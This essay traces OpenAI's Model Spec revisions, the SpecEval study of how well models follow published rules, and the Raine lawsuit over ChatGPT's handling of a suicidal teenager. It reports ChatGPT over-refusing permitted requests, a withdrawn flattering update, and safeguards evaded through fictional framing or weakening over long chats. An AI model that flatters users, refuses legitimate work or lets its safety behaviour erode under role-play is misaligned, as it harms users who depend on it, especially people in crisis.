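OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 8 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the draft combined documents the company already used, its own research and advice from outside experts.

OpenAI had also begun to use its written rules more directly in training. At launch, ChatGPT had learned from conversations and rankings, never from the guidelines. In a later method, deliberative alignment, OpenAI adds the text of a safety policy to a request and has a model reason about the policy before answering. It then removes the policy text and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. Yuan and colleagues built safe completions on this method.

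| Rules | What they changed about refusals |
|---|---|
| July 2022 reviewer guidelines, partly published in February 2023 | Refuse listed kinds of inappropriate content; write arguments on request unless they are inflammatory or dangerous |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Stay in the conversation with a user in distress |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Aims to cover every reason for refusing; adds "intellectual freedom" |
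| Model Spec, October 2025 | Clarifies how to respond to delusions and signs of mental distress |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Reorganises the rules around five values and drops most style guidance |

OpenAI made its boldest commitment in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which it intended to cover every reason its models should refuse. Read literally, this makes any refusal that the Spec doesn't justify an error, which gives critics a far better standard for judging refusals than the fragment of the rules they had in 2023. OpenAI also took the view that refusing to discuss a topic can itself be a form of agenda, which someone who asked for an essay on fossil fuels in December 2022 could have cited against a refusal.

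The same version lists three aims behind the rules, one of which is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Stewart Baker had joked in 2022 that ChatGPT behaved as if it had too many lawyers, and by OpenAI's own account, some caution on the company's behalf is intended.

The revision of 29 October 2026 arranges the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The rules now call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where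 people need protection. This is still recognisably the February 2023 scheme of defaults, customisation and outer bounds.

Constantin also reports that GPT may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise treat questions objectively. This rule is at least as permissive as the 2022 guidelines, which let ChatGPT write a one-sided essay on request.

OpenAI now keeps dated versions of its Model Spec online, so readers can compare them. In 2023, Boucher had complained that he could see only an old text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions were the same, and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users was essentially unchanged. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the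 model nor a reader what to do in a hard case. This matters for over-refusal, which is largely a problem of hard cases, because a model that has learned only from easy examples has to generalise to the hard ones.

OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In 2023 it had admitted the same gap between rules and behaviour more specifically, saying that ChatGPT refused things it should not.

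### Measuring the gap

Independent researchers had by then tried to measure how well models follow published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers split OpenAI's Spec into 46 statements and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 20 test prompts for each. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged whether each reply complied. The researchers were most interested in whether a company's own model would judge that the company's models follow its rules, which they considered the minimum to expect.

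Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules on 84% of the prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's on 64%. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules on 79% of the prompts according to the paper's introduction, but 74% according to its results.

The researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad replies, and many were deliberately difficult, so the result does not mean that a fifth of ordinary replies broke the rules. The scores for single statements are also unreliable. With 20 prompts, a model whose true rate was 74% would often score anywhere between 55% and 95% by chance. Over all 920 prompts, chance accounts for only a few points, so the overall figure is much more reliable, as long as one trusts the judges. GPT-4.1 was a rather harsh judge and Gemini a lenient one.

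Newer models did not always follow their developers' rules better than older ones. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's rules better than its successor GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also cited the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as a breach of a rule the company had already published.

The results on refusals are more encouraging for OpenAI. Its Spec asked for refusals of about a sentence, with an apology and no preaching, and its models did this well. Claude models followed OpenAI's rules better overall but did badly here because their refusals were long and could sound judgmental. OpenAI's models were also relatively good at presenting a variety of political opinions, whose absence had been a major complaint in 2022, but GPT-4.1 was weaker at avoiding political manipulation. The 2022 guidelines had the same tension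 between presenting political opinions and avoiding manipulation, as the speech for the Canadian oil industry showed.

Ahmed and colleagues blamed some failures on the rules themselves. They thought the wording of the statement about preventing imminent harm misled the judges about replies that respected its spirit. By November 2026 frontier developers around the world were publishing model specs. However, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

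### The self-harm rule of 2022

One change in the rules, on self-harm, has been raised in court. In the July 2022 guidelines, self-harm was among the subjects covered by the instruction "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Under the May 2024 Model Spec, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage self-harm, TIME reported. According to Futurism, it was to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable.

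Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, eventually for hours a day. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed on 22 October, they argued that the new wording removed a safeguard. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI weakened the rules a second time, two months before their son's death, by taking suicide and self-harm off a list of disallowed content (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

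The argument depends partly on what the 2022 rule covered. The guidelines dealt with requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A person who writes that they want to die is not asking for such content. On a plain reading, then, the rule required reviewers to refuse a request for a text glorifying suicide but did not address users in distress.

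The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 also classed self-harm requests as "sensitive", along with requests for medical advice, and counted them separately from requests for disallowed content. OpenAI was therefore probably already training for something other than a flat refusal of self-harm requests. Early ChatGPT tended to recommend a trusted friend or a professional, even to Simon Willison when he was only playing a game, which would be surprising if it had been instructed to say "I can't answer that" and stop.

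But a reviewer could have read the rule more widely, since a message describing someone's own suicidal thoughts arguably "depicts" self-harm. OpenAI published only part of its guidance and explained the rest to reviewers in weekly meetings. Its separate 2022 filter also had a single self-harm category, and OpenAI only later added separate ones for stated intent and instructions. Reviewers may likewise have grouped depictions, intent and instructions together. Their rankings would show how they read the rule, but OpenAI has not released them.

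The narrower reading seems more likely, though not by a huge margin. If it is right, the May 2024 Spec filled a gap for users in distress, and the family goes too far in describing a refusal protocol that lasted from 2022 to 2024. The February 2025 change is separate because it concerned a list of content the model was not to produce. Even if the family is wrong about the rule's history, they could still be right that ChatGPT was unsafe for their son.

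### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company argues that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, consulted other sources, got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending his questions were for a fictional character, and told the chatbot that he had reached out to his family and got no response. The company also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

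The last point helps OpenAI's case that the model did not ignore the danger, but a system that recognised a crisis a hundred times also had a hundred chances to do more. The family wants it to do more automatically. Their demands include age checks, parental controls and an end to any conversation in which methods come up, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

Users had been getting answers through fictional characters since ChatGPT's first week, so OpenAI had known about this weakness for more than two years. In response to the first complaint, it had also said publicly that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges. Daily Journal reported OpenAI's example of a model that correctly offers a hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer its safeguards should prevent. If that is what happened, the model's failure to follow its rules mattered more than how the rules were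 worded.

TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They have asked for a jury trial. OpenAI was still contesting the claims in the spring of 2026, and by the autumn the Raines' suit was one of many. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. Their complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time.

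### Does a flat refusal help someone in distress?

Nobody has tested well whether ChatGPT can help people work through their feelings, though the parties to the legal dispute assume an answer. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can offer people "a supportive space" to do so and steer them towards friends, family or a professional. Its evidence comes from tests of whether replies meet standards it developed with clinicians.

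More than 170 clinicians reviewed over 1,800 replies and judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on the company's own difficult test prompts about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 in August 2025 to 0.933 after an update that October, which means failures fell from about 13% to 7%.

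These numbers show that the replies got closer to what clinicians recommend, which is worth something. But they measure the text of the replies, not what happened to the people who read them, and they don't compare supportive replies with flat refusals. Finding out which kind of reply helps people more would require following people who had received one or the other, and such a trial would be ethically difficult to run.

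There are sensible arguments both for refusing to answer a user in crisis and for continuing the conversation. Someone who gets only "I can't answer that" does not get a crisis line's number, and may feel turned away at the worst moment or go somewhere with no safeguards at all. But a chatbot that keeps talking has to get hundreds of replies right, and OpenAI says its safeguards weaken over long exchanges. A short, warm reply that gives crisis contacts and urges the person to talk to someone avoids some of both risks, though it offers less company than a lonely user may want.

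ChatGPT can refuse a request without ending the conversation. OpenAI now says it trains the model to withhold dangerous information, calm the situation and guide the user towards support. It has also added training to help the model connect an ordinary-looking request with signs of distress earlier in the conversation, without overreacting in ordinary conversations. Grading each reply by itself is not enough, because the same harmless-looking answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. The model has to infer who is asking and why, which safe completions were supposed to make less important.

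OpenAI has added stricter principles for users under 18, which call for extra care with self-harm, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI applies the principles to users who say they are under 18. It also uses a model to estimate users' ages, and defaults to the under-18 experience when it is not confident about someone's age.
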